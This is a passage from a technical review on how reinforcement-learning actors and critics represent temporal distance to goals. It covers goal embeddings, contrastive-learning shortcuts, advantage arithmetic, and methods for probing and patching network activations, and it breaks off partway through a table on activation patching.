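In all these methods, the distance belongs to the critic, and the actor is a separate network. Dual goal representations give the actor part of the distance information directly. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by its temporal distances from every state. If the states are s₁ to s_K, the goal becomes the list

[ d(s₁,g), d(s₂,g), …, d(s_K,g) ]

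In the 5×5 grid, the list for a goal has 22 entries, one for each open square. No single entry always holds the distance from the agent's current square, so the policy has to use the current state to find the right entries.

Park and colleagues prove that this list is sufficient, which means that some policy can act optimally from the state and the list alone. Their proof constructs a policy that looks up the distance d in the list for each state an action might lead to, then averages γ^d over those states. The policy takes the action with the highest average. In a deterministic grid, this means moving to the neighbouring square with the smallest distance.

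The proof shows only that such a policy exists. The policy requires information about where each action leads, and a trained network may choose actions in some other way. Hyeon and colleagues examine the separate question of whether a goal code sufficient for estimating value is also sufficient for choosing actions.

The proof also relies on distances from all states. A practical version might use only a sample of states, called landmarks. If the landmarks are (1,3) and (5,3), both on the middle row, the goals (2,2) and (2,4) are both at distances 2 and 6, so no policy could tell them apart from this input. Adding the corner (1,1) as a landmark separates them, because it is at distance 2 from the first goal and 4 from the second.

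Park and colleagues tested landmarks on Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches its own light and those next to it. They picked 64 random boards as landmarks and calculated the exact number of presses from each one to the current board and to the goal. Agents that received these distances learned much faster and solved more puzzles than agents that received the current and goal boards themselves. The boards contain the same information, so the advantage comes from how it is represented. The researchers supplied the distances, so the agents did not have to learn them.

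#### From landmarks to an inner product

For larger problems, Park and colleagues replace the list with a learned embedding. They train a critic that outputs the inner product ψ(s)·φ(g), where ψ encodes the state and φ encodes the goal. They then give φ(g) to a separate policy as its goal input. The inner product is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each embedding when the other is fixed.

In the ledge example, suppose the state encoder outputs (1, 0) for the top and (0, 1) for the bottom, while the goal encoder outputs (0, 9) for the top and (1, 0) for the bottom. The goal embedding for the top is then the list of distances to the top, and its dot product with a state embedding gives the distance from that state. Because states and goals have separate encoders, the formula can store both the distance of 1 from top to bottom and the distance of 9 from bottom to top. It can approximate any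 distance function if the embeddings are long enough, but it isn't guaranteed to satisfy the triangle inequality.

In practice, the embeddings usually have 256 entries, and no entry has to be the distance from a particular landmark. The inner product also approximates the discounted value, which must be converted with a logarithm to get the distance. The policy receives φ(g) but not ψ(s), so it would have to learn its own version of the state encoder to recover the distance, and its training doesn't require that. Sakib and colleagues corrupt these distances to test whether policies depend on them.

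On 13 OGBench tasks, using φ(g) instead of the original goal raised average success from 34% to 41% with one learning method, from 33% to 39% with a second and from 20% to 23% with a third. When Park and colleagues replaced the inner product with a symmetric distance, average success was 38%, compared with 42% for the inner product. The symmetric version was much worse at moving a single cube (66% compared with 90%) but better at rearranging everyday objects (82% compared with 71%).

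Encoding the state and goal separately can also hurt performance. When Park and colleagues gave agents button puzzles as images, every agent that encoded the state and goal images separately failed completely, including an ordinary agent with no special goal representation. That same agent solved 22% of the smaller puzzles and 65% of the larger ones when it processed both images together from the first layer. A network that processes both images together can compare them button by button, while a separate goal encoder has to preserve every detail that might matter later.

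Lei and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback by adjusting the goal embedding to the current state. Success improved on nearly all the navigation tasks that didn't use images, but stayed the same or fell on robot-arm tasks and puzzles.

### Where the embeddings lose track of distance

The derivation of the contrastive critic assumes that training finds the best possible solution. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) showed that training finds a shortcut instead in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze. Each run takes place in a different maze, and the embeddings formed a tight, isolated cluster for each maze because they mostly encoded the layout of the walls.

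The cause is how the mismatched goals are chosen. If every example in a batch comes from a different maze, the network can pick out the true match by comparing walls. It then classifies almost perfectly without encoding whether the goal is 2 steps away or 200, so training does little to make it learn the difference.

Drawing mismatched goals from the same maze would solve this in principle, because the network could no longer use the walls to reject them. But it may not be obvious which parts of a state stay fixed, so Ziarko and colleagues include several examples from each run in a batch. Some mismatched goals then come from the same run but a different time, and the network has to use timing to reject them. The new embeddings followed the order of events in a run and lined up across runs.

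A similar shortcut exists even when nothing stays fixed. In well-scrambled parts of Rubik's Cube runs, counting the positions at which two cubes differ is enough to tell true matches from mismatches 90% of the time. Like Manhattan distance in a maze, this count usually correlates with temporal distance but doesn't measure the number of moves required.

The repaired method outperformed earlier ones on four of five puzzles. It also solved the Rubik's Cube from any starting position by following the embeddings alone. It needed fewer search steps than a standard search algorithm, but its solutions were longer. If the distances had been exact, always moving to the neighbour closest to the goal would have given the shortest solution. The embeddings are therefore useful for choosing moves, but they don't accurately count the moves remaining. In Sokoban, the distances can't be fully accurate because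 the method assumes they are the same in both directions, and an agent can push a box into a corner but can't pull it back out.

#### Contact with objects

Robot arms raise a different difficulty when the goal is a position for a cube. As the gripper moves towards the cube, the number of actions left falls, but the state-change count for that position stays the same because the cube hasn't moved. Once the gripper touches the cube, the same kind of arm movement starts to change both.

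Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, argue that contrastive embeddings are poorly suited to the switch that occurs when a robot makes contact with an object. When a robot walks or navigates, its embedding tends to change smoothly, and repeating one linear operation can predict the embedding n steps later. In manipulation, one operation describes the object before contact, but contact adds a sudden shift that depends on the action and the positions of the gripper and the object.

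Contact is brief, so few of the sampled pairs of states clearly show its effect. The critic may also misjudge the shift, and that error carries over into its predictions of where the object ends up. This matters most when the robot can't correct the object's path after contact, as with an air-hockey puck.

Their remedy is to sample more goals from moments when the gripper and the object are about as far apart as they are at contact, a distance that someone has to supply in advance. Performance improved by about 20% on average in simulation, and a real air-hockey robot hit its goals 60% of the time instead of 25%. The improvement fits their explanation, but it doesn't show how accurate the critic's distances around contact became. More practice with contact could also help the policy directly.

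#### Goals given in words

*PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies contrastive RL to a large robot model whose goals are written instructions. An instruction stays the same throughout a demonstration, so training can't draw a different goal from each later moment. *PRTS* instead weights each moment by γ^(T−t), where T − t is the number of steps left.

As in Sokoban, the model can take a shortcut. It can match a moment to its instruction just by recognising the task, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this pushes all moments of a task towards the same score. They therefore also train the model in the other direction, to distribute probability over all the moments in the batch given an instruction, with larger shares for those nearer the end of the task. The optimal score is then (T − t) ln γ plus a constant that depends on the instruction, so it is again linear in the number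 of steps left. These are steps of the human or robot demonstration, so a slow demonstration produces a long distance.

The model achieved leading results on several simulated benchmarks and on 14 real-world tasks. Its gains were especially large on long tasks, tasks with a lot of contact, and tasks with new instructions. Its success on new instructions could be because its representation of progress carried over to them, but better general features from the extra training could produce the same result.

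The model's layout also limits how the distance score could influence its actions. During pretraining, the embeddings come from extra positions added to the input, and Zhang and colleagues arranged the connections so that these positions leave the action predictions unchanged. The action predictions therefore never receive the distance score, and learning to estimate distance can affect them only by changing the weights that both computations share.

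## What a policy needs to know about distance

A critic has to represent the distance to the goal, because the value it outputs depends on that distance. An actor only has to choose an action, which takes less information.

The advantage of an action is the return from taking it and then acting optimally, minus the return from acting optimally straight away. Suppose the reward is −1 per step, without discounting. The value of a state s is then −d(s), where d is its temporal distance to the goal. An action that leads from s to s′ has

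advantage = −1 − d(s′) + d(s)

A step closer to the goal has an advantage of 0, an action that leaves the distance unchanged has −1, and a step away has −2. These numbers are the same whether the goal is 3 steps away or 3,000.

In the 5×5 grid with the wall, an agent at (2,3) is 7 steps from the goal at (5,3). Moving north or south takes it to a square 6 steps away, so both moves have an advantage of 0. Moving east, into the wall, has an advantage of −1, and moving west, away from the goal, has an advantage of −2. If the goal were at the end of a 100-step corridor starting at (5,3), every distance would grow by 100, but all four advantages would stay the same.

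In a maze, the actor only has to identify which neighbouring squares are closest to the goal. With four possible moves, specifying the best one takes at most two bits of information, whatever the maze's size.

The actor may still have to compute distances to find the best move. Suppose the goal is at (5,2). From (2,3), the route around the north end of the wall takes 6 moves and the route around the south end takes 8. In an unfamiliar maze, the actor could work out both lengths and compare them to tell which route is shorter. Its later layers could then keep the direction and discard the lengths. An actor that only sees one maze could instead memorise the best move for every pair of square and goal.

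Absolute distance matters more when there is a deadline. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a task in which an agent has 12 steps to collect a large object and a small one. It runs out of time if it goes for the large one first, so the best first move depends on how many steps each route takes. Without a deadline, an agent choosing between equal discounted rewards at distances d₁ and d₂ needs only the difference between the distances, because that difference determines the ratio of γ^d₁ to γ^d₂.

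### What discounting leaves behind

With discounting, a step closer to the goal still has an advantage of 0. An action that leaves the distance at d has an advantage of −γ^d, and a step away has an advantage of −(γ^d + γ^(d+1)). The actions rank in the same order at every distance, but the differences between their advantages shrink as the goal gets further away.

This could affect an actor's behaviour. Hyeon and colleagues train actors with advantage-weighted regression, a common method in which the actor learns to imitate recorded actions. Each action is weighted in proportion to e^(β × advantage), where β sets how much advantages matter. The last column shows how often an actor that fitted these weights perfectly would step away from the goal if β were 3, γ were 0.99, and the recordings contained equal numbers of steps towards the goal and away from it.

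| Distance to goal | Advantage of a step away | Steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1.84 | 0.4% |
| 100 | −0.73 | 10% |
| 500 | −0.013 | 49% |

Distance could therefore show up as weaker preferences far from the goal. If it did, an observer could estimate the distance from the actor's action probabilities, without looking at its hidden activations. This is a prediction from the formula, and it doesn't apply to an actor that always takes its top-rated action.

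The strength of the preference also depends on the reward scheme. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, a 2022 paper, gives the example of an agent that has to walk to the far end of a one-dimensional chain. With γ = 0.95, the gap in value between the best and second-best actions is about 0.0485 if each step gives a reward of −1, but only 0.0024 if the agent instead receives a reward of 1 at the goal. The factor of 20 between the gaps is 1/(1 − γ). The distance is the same in both cases, so a weak preference alone doesn't show that the goal is far away.

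#### Do preferences weaken with distance?

van Seijen and colleagues ran a related experiment, using agents that have no separate actor and simply take the action with the highest estimated value. The agents had to learn to go left everywhere in a chain of 50 states, with rewards only at the two ends. A low discount factor makes the gap between the two actions tiny in states far from the reward. An agent that stored a separate value for every state and action nevertheless performed well at all discount factors. Agents that shared parameters between neighbouring states, as neural networks do, failed when the discount factor fell below a threshold.

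Two further experiments contradicted the explanation that the gaps were too small. Multiplying all rewards by 100 made every gap 100 times larger, and adding 100 to every value made the gaps much smaller relative to the values. Neither change significantly affected the results.

The researchers proposed that the real problem was how much the gaps between action values differed from state to state. An error that is harmless near the reward may reverse the ranking of actions far from it. To make the gaps more even, they trained agents on the logarithm of the value, which greatly improved performance at low discount factors. Since the logarithm turns a discounted value back into a distance, these agents were roughly learning distances.

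These experiments suggest that discounting makes it harder to learn the right action far from the goal. They don't show whether an actor's preferences get weaker there, because these agents take the action with the highest estimated value, even if it is only slightly higher than the rest.

A direct test would compare an actor's action probabilities in states at different distances, with the same number of good moves in each. It would also have to vary the discount factor, because preferences far from the goal could be weak for other reasons, such as noisier value estimates or fewer visits during training. If discounting is the cause, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 should strengthen the preferences, since at distance 100 it changes the advantage of moving one step away from the goal from −0.73 to −1.21.

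### Distance without direction

An actor can't choose actions well if it knows only its distance to the goal. Hyeon and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can move one step left or right on a number line. For an agent at s and a goal at g, they compare describing the goal by the signed difference, s − g, with describing it by the distance, |s − g|.

Either description is enough to calculate the exact value, because the value depends only on |s − g|. But goals at s + 1 and s − 1 are both at distance 1 and require opposite actions. An actor that receives only the distance gets the same input in both cases, so it can't act optimally in both. (With a memory, it could take a step, check whether the distance fell and turn around if not, but this would sometimes waste two steps.)

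The example is consistent with the advantage argument, even though that argument uses only distances. The advantage depends on the distances to the goal from the squares the agent could move to, while |s − g| is only the distance from its current square.

Hyeon and colleagues turn this into a general definition. Let S be the current state, G the goal, A the optimal action and Z a code that describes the goal to the actor. The code may depend on the state as well as the goal. It is action-sufficient if

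I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

The left-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much more one would learn about the optimal action, A, from seeing the goal after seeing the state and the code. A code is value-sufficient if the same condition holds with the optimal value, V, in place of A.

Their main result is that value sufficiency doesn't guarantee action sufficiency. For a value-sufficient code, the missing information about the action is

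I(A; G | S, Z) = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

The first term on the right is the information the goal would add for someone who knows only the state and the value. The second is how much of that information the code supplies. On the number line, if the goal is equally likely to be on either side, the first term is 1 bit. The signed difference supplies that bit, but the distance supplies none of it, so 1 bit is missing. Hyeon and colleagues also prove that missing information limits how closely any actor using the code can match the optimal policy, even with unlimited data.

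This problem can't arise if the code depends only on the goal and gives the exact value from every state. The value is 0 only when the agent is at the goal, so two different goals can't have the same code. Such a code must identify the goal completely, including everything needed to choose an action. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' proof that a list of distances from every state is enough to act optimally. But the code also can't leave out irrelevant details of the goal.

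#### Testing codes in a small grid

To measure these quantities exactly, Hyeon and colleagues built a 4×4 grid in which an agent moves a red and a blue cube. Each goal specifies one cube and its target square. The world has only 4,352 states and 32 goals, so a program can calculate every shortest path. The table shows how much information each of four codes lacks, where 0 means nothing is missing.

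| What the code contains | Missing about the action | Missing about the value |
|---|---|---|
| Directions and distances | 0 | 0 |
| Directions only | 0.0003 | 0.99 |
| Distances only | 0.08 | 0 |
| Value only | 0.23 | 0 |

The directions and distances are from the agent to the cube and from the cube to its target. Knowing the two distances separately is more useful than knowing the value, which depends on their total. For example, if the agent is empty-handed and its distance to the cube is 0, it is standing on the right cube and should pick it up.

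The researchers also generated 2,000 random codes. They tested codes with a policy that averages the optimal actions for all goals sharing a code. The policy's success depended much more on how much information the code lacked about the action than on how much it lacked about the value. A code containing only directions can therefore support nearly optimal behaviour while revealing little about how many steps remain.

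Directions are unusually informative in that grid, however, because it has no walls. In the 5×5 grid with the wall, goals at (4,3) and (3,5) are both southeast of an agent at (2,1), but the best first move is east for the first and south for the second. An action-sufficient code for this grid has to reflect both where the goal is and how the wall affects the routes.

#### Robot arms

The larger experiments use HIQL, a method that splits the agent into a planner and an actor. The planner chooses a subgoal about 25 steps ahead and passes the actor a code of 10 numbers describing it. HIQL normally learns this code while training the critic. Hyeon and colleagues instead learned it while training the actor, which raised success rates on all the tasks they tried. These are some of the results:

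| Task | Code learned with the critic | Code learned with the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Everyday objects | 56% | 78% |
| Cube task with images | 5% | 53% |

Part of the improvement could have come from the planner, which predicted the new codes with less error. To rule this out as the only cause, the researchers gave the actors perfect subgoals from the benchmark's own planner. The actor-trained code still did much better on the cube tasks, even though the critic's values rose reliably along the best routes.

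Another way to learn the code is with a critic that takes a candidate action as input. An accurate critic of this kind has to encode what happens after each action, so its code should contain the comparison the actor needs. Hyeon and colleagues prove that a code sufficient for these action values is also action-sufficient, provided that the optimal policy gives equally good actions equal probability. In practice, this code matched the actor-trained one with two cubes (both 42%) but did worse with three (32% compared with 41%).

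Performance depends on more than the goal code. GCIQL, which has neither a planner nor a learned goal code, succeeded 69% of the time with two cubes, more often than any version of HIQL, but only 1% of the time with four.

Actors may still encode distance. Hyeon and colleagues prove that if an actor's training loss is close to the lowest possible, its code can lack only a little of the information needed to choose actions. The proof doesn't limit what else the code may contain, and the robot-arm experiments didn't measure distance in the actor-trained codes.

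### What separate actors and critics encode

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use the game Ninja to show that a policy and its critic need different information. Ninja is part of the Procgen collection, which generates new levels automatically. Two levels start with equivalent scenes, and in both the best action is to move right, but a trained agent takes 24 steps to complete one and 50 to complete the other. With a reward of 10 at the end and γ = 0.999, the starting positions are worth about 9.8 and 9.5. The agent sees only part of each level, so its critic has to identify the level from incidental details, such as the background colour, to get the values right.

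The agent was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that trains an actor and a critic together. The two often share most of their layers, so the shared layers may encode the number of steps remaining only because the critic needs it. Finding distance there would be weak evidence that the actor needs it.

Raileanu and Fergus used separate policy and value networks, and trained the policy network to predict advantages as well as actions. Over the course of a Ninja level, the predicted value rose steadily, while the predicted advantage showed no clear trend. This fits the advantage argument, but it isn't a useful test of whether discounting weakens preferences, because with γ = 0.999 the advantage of a step away from the goal changes by only about 5% over 50 steps.

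The researchers also tried to remove information about the remaining steps from the policy network. A second network received the policy network's encodings of two moments from the same run and guessed which came first, and they trained the policy network to make this guess harder. On a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100, the average score on new levels was 163.7 with this extra training and 162.3 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

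The smallest of the six weights the researchers tried for this part of the training worked best, so the training may have removed very little information about the order of events from the encodings. If it had removed all of that information, the encodings couldn't have contained the number of remaining steps either, and the result would have shown that the actor didn't need that number.

#### Measuring the difference

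In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what separate actors and critics encode. They begin with an imaginary assembly line where an agent accepts or rejects one part at a time. The simplest representation that lets the actor choose perfectly has two states, one for good parts and one for defective ones. The critic needs to know how many parts are left, since that affects the total future reward. The simplest representation for the critic doesn't contain enough information to choose the right action.

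Trained networks don't necessarily find the simplest representation. To see what they encode, Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen with three algorithms, using either shared or separate networks. They took 4,096 moments from each trained agent's runs and estimated the mutual information between the activations and four quantities. The table shows how separating the networks changed these estimates for PPO.

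| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the current state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues conclude that actors specialise in information relevant to actions, while critics specialise in value and in how the environment changes over time. The contrast is clear in the first, third and fourth rows, but value information increased almost as much in the actor as in the critic.

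The researchers attribute the actor's increase in value information to the data. Separating the networks changed which situations the agent visited, and its observations there contained more information about value. The actor extracted about 90% of the value information available in the observations, compared with 89% for a shared network and 94% for the separate critic. The gap between actor and critic was much larger for information about the level's identity, of which the actor extracted 52% and the critic 88%.

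Adding other training objectives changed how much value information the actor kept. A PPO actor also trained to predict how the environment changes kept all the information about actions but only 63% of the value information, though the latter figure has a wide margin of error. With an added objective that arranges activations by value, the actor kept 99% of the value information but only 88% of the information about actions, and its performance was generally worse.

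If the only reward is for reaching a goal, value depends on the distance to that goal. These results therefore suggest that critics in such tasks will encode distance, and that actors may well retain much of this information even though choosing actions doesn't require it.

Garcin and colleagues didn't directly test what a policy needs to know about distance. Their agents received no separate goal, and the researchers measured value instead of distance. In many Procgen games, value also depends on things like enemies and points. Their measure, mutual information, doesn't show whether a simple probe could read out a quantity or whether the actor uses it.

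### Early searches inside actors

Even before training, a network's activations can be arranged by closeness to a target. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, studied a simulated robot that learned to pick up an object, with a reward that rose as its gripper approached. The actor and critic shared a network, and when the researchers plotted its hidden activations in three dimensions, moments with similar rewards were close together.

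But an untrained network with random weights showed a similar pattern when its input was a compressed version of the camera image, produced by a separately trained network. It showed no such pattern when its input was the raw image. The pattern must have come from the compressed input, not from learning to reach the object.

In 2024, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked more directly for a representation of value inside an actor. They trained PPO agents to play Pong against each other and mostly studied one whose actor and critic were separate networks. They expected that the actor might need an internal representation of value to choose its actions, and they used two kinds of probe to look for it.

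The supervised probes learned to predict the critic's output from the activations in each layer. The researchers trained the unsupervised probes without any values, using an adaptation of Contrast Consistent Search, a method that looks for a quantity with a known logical structure. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the same moment should have opposite values from the two players' points of view. The probe learned to give opposite outputs for the two views, with an extra term in its training objective to stop it from outputting 0 every time.

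In late layers of the critic, the unsupervised probe found directions in the activations that resembled value. In the actor, it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching, and only the supervised probe found value.

The unsupervised probe's mistake is understandable because the side the ball is on also reverses when the players swap views, so opposite outputs are not enough to identify value. The supervised probe avoids this problem, but it may have computed the value itself from the ball's position.

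Dumas and colleagues describe their work as an initial exploration, and they judged the probes by watching them during games rather than measuring their accuracy. The critic also estimated the true value poorly, rating most positions as roughly even until the ball had passed the agent.

The method needs two opposing players, so it can't be applied directly to an agent walking to a goal. For single-player games, the team proposed training a probe on the actor's activations to satisfy the Bellman equation, using the rewards the agent received. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the probe's output would have to rise by 1 with each step towards the goal, so the distance could be read from it. A commenter objected that giving the probe the true rewards was "cheating". Using them would make the probe supervised, with the same risk as in Pong.

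## How to test whether activations contain distance

Like the supervised value probe in Pong, a distance probe may compute the answer itself, in this case from the positions of the agent, the goal and the walls. A useful experiment has to show that the agent's network, rather than the probe, did the path-finding.

### Running a probe

The experimenter first chooses a label, the number the probe has to predict. Arghal and colleagues use the length of the shortest path, which they compute with A*, a standard search algorithm. This suits an agent that sees the whole map. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that see only the four squares around them. Its label is the length of the shortest path given the squares revealed so far, with unseen squares treated as free. In the 5×5 grid with the wall, such an agent would start at (1,3) with a label of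 4. When it reached (2,3) and found (3,3) blocked, the label would be 5, because the squares above and below (3,3) would still count as free. The true distance from (2,3) is 7.

The researcher then runs the agent on many states and goals and records its activations at every layer. Some networks have several vectors per layer, so the researcher also has to pick a position. A language model has one vector per token at each layer, and Luo and colleagues read the one for the last token in the prompt, before the model writes anything. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studies a network that draws a complete route through a 30×30 maze. The network has vectors for every square and updates them over 16 rounds, so a researcher can probe each square's vectors separately for its distance to the goal.

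The data then need to be split by maze rather than by state. Neighbouring squares in one maze often have similar activations and distances that differ by 1, so a probe trained on one square could predict the other's distance by memorizing the first. Rodrigues and Kang train on 800 mazes and test on 200 others when they probe for facts about the whole route. Luo and colleagues use 1,200 maps for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The validation maps matter because using the test maps to pick the best of dozens of layers would inflate the score.

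A linear probe predicts the distance as a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, while a nonlinear probe uses a small neural network. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is present but takes further computation to extract. In one part of Rodrigues and Kang's network, switching to a nonlinear probe raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, mostly when predicting whether the drawn route connected the start to the goal.

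Three measures describe how well the predicted distances match the true ones. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, in steps. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared differences between the true distances and their average. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Rank correlation measures only how well the predictions order the states by distance.

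These measures can hide a failure to represent walls. Suppose the goal in the 5×5 grid is at (5,3), and a readout returns the Manhattan distance for each of the other 21 open squares. Only six of those squares are detour states.

| Measure | All 21 squares | Six detour states |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.76 | 2.67 |
| R² | 0.54 | −15.9 |
| Rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The first column looks like partial success at measuring path length, even though the readout ignores the wall completely. The R² in the second column is extreme partly because the true distances there only range from 6 to 8, so even moderate errors are large relative to their spread. Rodrigues and Kang had the same problem when they probed for each square's distance to the goal, and they marked the R² as unreliable because the label was nearly constant.

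Yes-or-no labels have a similar weakness. Rodrigues and Kang's probes were about 98% accurate at identifying squares within 5 steps of the goal. But at most 61 of the 900 squares in a 30×30 grid can be that close, so if every square were sampled equally often, a probe that always answered "no" would be right at least 93% of the time.

### A probe that always succeeds

Sakib and colleagues found a more basic problem in antmaze-large, a benchmark task in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a large maze that never changes. Nonlinear probes trained to predict temporal distance scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether the goal was given as its two raw coordinates, a fixed random projection, or a learned representation, so their scores barely distinguished the learned representation from the other two.

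The raw coordinates contain nothing about walls, so the probe must have learned the maze from its training labels. This is always possible in a fixed maze. The 5×5 grid has 22 open squares, which make 484 pairs of a state and a goal. A probe that can identify both squares needs only a table of 484 numbers to give every distance correctly. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information.

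Any activations that preserve the identity of the state and the goal are therefore guaranteed a high score in a fixed maze, so the score doesn't show what the agent's network computed. A weaker probe doesn't automatically fix this. When Sakib and colleagues used a bilinear probe, a random projection with 256 numbers scored higher than the raw goal. The projection adds no information about the maze, but its format suits that probe better.

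### Ruling out other explanations

The simplest control is to train the same probe on the raw input. If it predicts distance as well from the input as from the hidden activations, the network's processing hasn't made distance easier for the probe to read. A second control is to train the probe on activations from an untrained copy of the network. Random layers can also make distance easier to read, so the probe has to do better on the trained network's activations to show that training helped.

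*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) used this control on networks that remember what an agent saw while exploring. The probe had to reconstruct the maze's walls from the network's memory and the agent's position. A linear probe did poorly because it couldn't combine the two, and accuracy rose until the probe had four layers. A probe that powerful raises the suspicion that it worked out the layout itself instead of reading it from memory. But on an untrained network, the same probe barely beat a constant guess, which was right 80.8% of the time, so it needed a trained memory to get the layout.

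To rule out coordinates as the explanation for a probe's accuracy, the probe has to outperform Manhattan and straight-line distance, especially in states where the agent must take a detour. Straight-line distance is an important baseline because agents respond to it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examined 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and found that the straight-line distance to the cheese predicted the agent's choice even after controlling for the number of steps.

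Success on detour states in unseen mazes also rules out a memorised table of distances, though a powerful probe could still compute paths itself if the activations contain the map. This test only works for networks that receive the walls as input. In antmaze-large, the network receives the robot's position and joint readings but no map, so any information about the walls must be in its weights. Even if it had learned its training maze perfectly, its distances would be wrong in a new one.

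#### Labels that should be unreadable

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can memorise by giving it a control task. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech. In the control task, each word had a randomly chosen label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They call the difference between the probe's accuracies on the two tasks selectivity.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
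|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and could memorise almost anything. Shrinking it helped, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. Low selectivity means that one can't tell whether the probe used the relevant structure, as Barez and colleagues note. It doesn't show that the information is missing.

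The equivalent for distance is to give each pair of state and goal a random number. However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random labels make a poor comparison, because the best solution is memorisation and the task no longer resembles the real one. Distances have a lot of structure. For example, the distances from two neighbouring squares to the same goal differ by at most 1. Real distances might be easier for a probe to learn than random numbers for that reason alone.

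Distances from a different maze would be a more closely matched control. In the 5×5 grid, one could turn the wall on its side, so that it fills (2,3), (3,3) and (4,3), and train a second probe to predict the new distances from the same activations. The two sets of labels are equally smooth, but the agent learned only the original maze. If simple probes predict both sets equally well on squares that are open in both mazes, the activations probably contain positions rather than path lengths. Unlike testing on unseen mazes, this control would work when the maze is fixed.

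#### Elapsed time

On a shortest route of L steps, the distance left after t steps is L − t. If most routes have similar lengths, a network that only counts its steps will appear to encode distance.

*Goal-Drift Probes*, a 2026 paper, deals with a similar problem in a language-model agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. Its probes predicted failure three steps ahead with a score of 0.989, where guessing gives 0.5. Failure could simply be more likely after late steps, so the researchers removed from the activations everything about the step number that a linear probe could read. The score stayed at or above 0.939 in every layer, but this method can miss nonlinear traces of time, such as an activation that peaks halfway through a run.

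Shuffling labels can show whether a probe predicts distance using more than the step number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffle the labels among states at the same position. The equivalent control for distance is to shuffle the labels among states recorded at the same step number. A probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must be using more than the step number.

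### Min-plus decoding

Sakib and colleagues avoid training a probe altogether. Their goal representation φ(g) is the list of landmark distances that Park and colleagues proposed, so the entry φᵢ(g) for landmark aᵢ should equal d(aᵢ,g). They estimate the distance from a state s to the goal as

d̂(s,g) = minᵢ [ d(aᵢ,s) + φᵢ(g) ]

Each sum is the length of a trip from the state to the goal by way of one landmark, and the formula picks the shortest. (In these mazes, every trip is equally long in both directions.)

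Take the 5×5 grid with its original wall, with the agent at (2,2) and the goal at (5,3):

| Landmark | Distance to agent | Entry for the goal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (2,4) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| (1,5) | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The smallest sum is 6, which is the true distance, while the Manhattan distance is 4. With exact entries, the estimate is never too low, because every sum is the length of a real trip. It is too high if no landmark lies on a shortest route. Without (3,1), for example, the estimate would be 8.

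The formula has no adjustable weights, so it can't learn the maze from examples. If the first entry were 9 instead of 4, the estimate would become 8, whereas a trained probe could learn to correct the error. Sakib and colleagues checked the formula with every square as a landmark and reproduced the true distances to within rounding error. With a table of random numbers that still identified each goal, the rank correlation between decoded and true distances was 0.004.

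The method can be used only if we know what each entry is supposed to mean. It also takes the distances from the landmarks to the agent from the true map, so it tests only the goal's half of the calculation. It can measure the quality of a goal representation, but it can't be used to search for distance in ordinary hidden layers, where units aren't assigned to landmarks.

The min-plus formula can supply a specific prediction about how a network works. Sakib and colleagues trained some agents with attention, a mechanism that assigns a weight to each landmark and could therefore carry out the min-plus calculation. In two trained agents, the landmark that the formula selects received 1.59 and 1.43 times the weight expected by chance. But the landmark nearest the goal, wherever the agent was, received 2.52 and 1.85 times the chance weight, so a simpler rule fits better. The agents were attending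 to the area around the goal rather than finding the shortest route through a landmark.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether a policy uses distance, researchers have to intervene. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different behaviour.
2. Run the network on the first and save its activations.
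3. Run it on the second, but overwrite some activations with the saved ones.
4. Check how far the output moves towards the output for the first input.
5. Repeat for other layers or components.

Patching only traces whatever differs between the two inputs, so the choice of pair decides what the result can mean. Consider an agent at (2,3) in the 5×5 grid, with the goal at (5,2). Three possible changes to the input have different effects:

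| Change | Distance | Best move |
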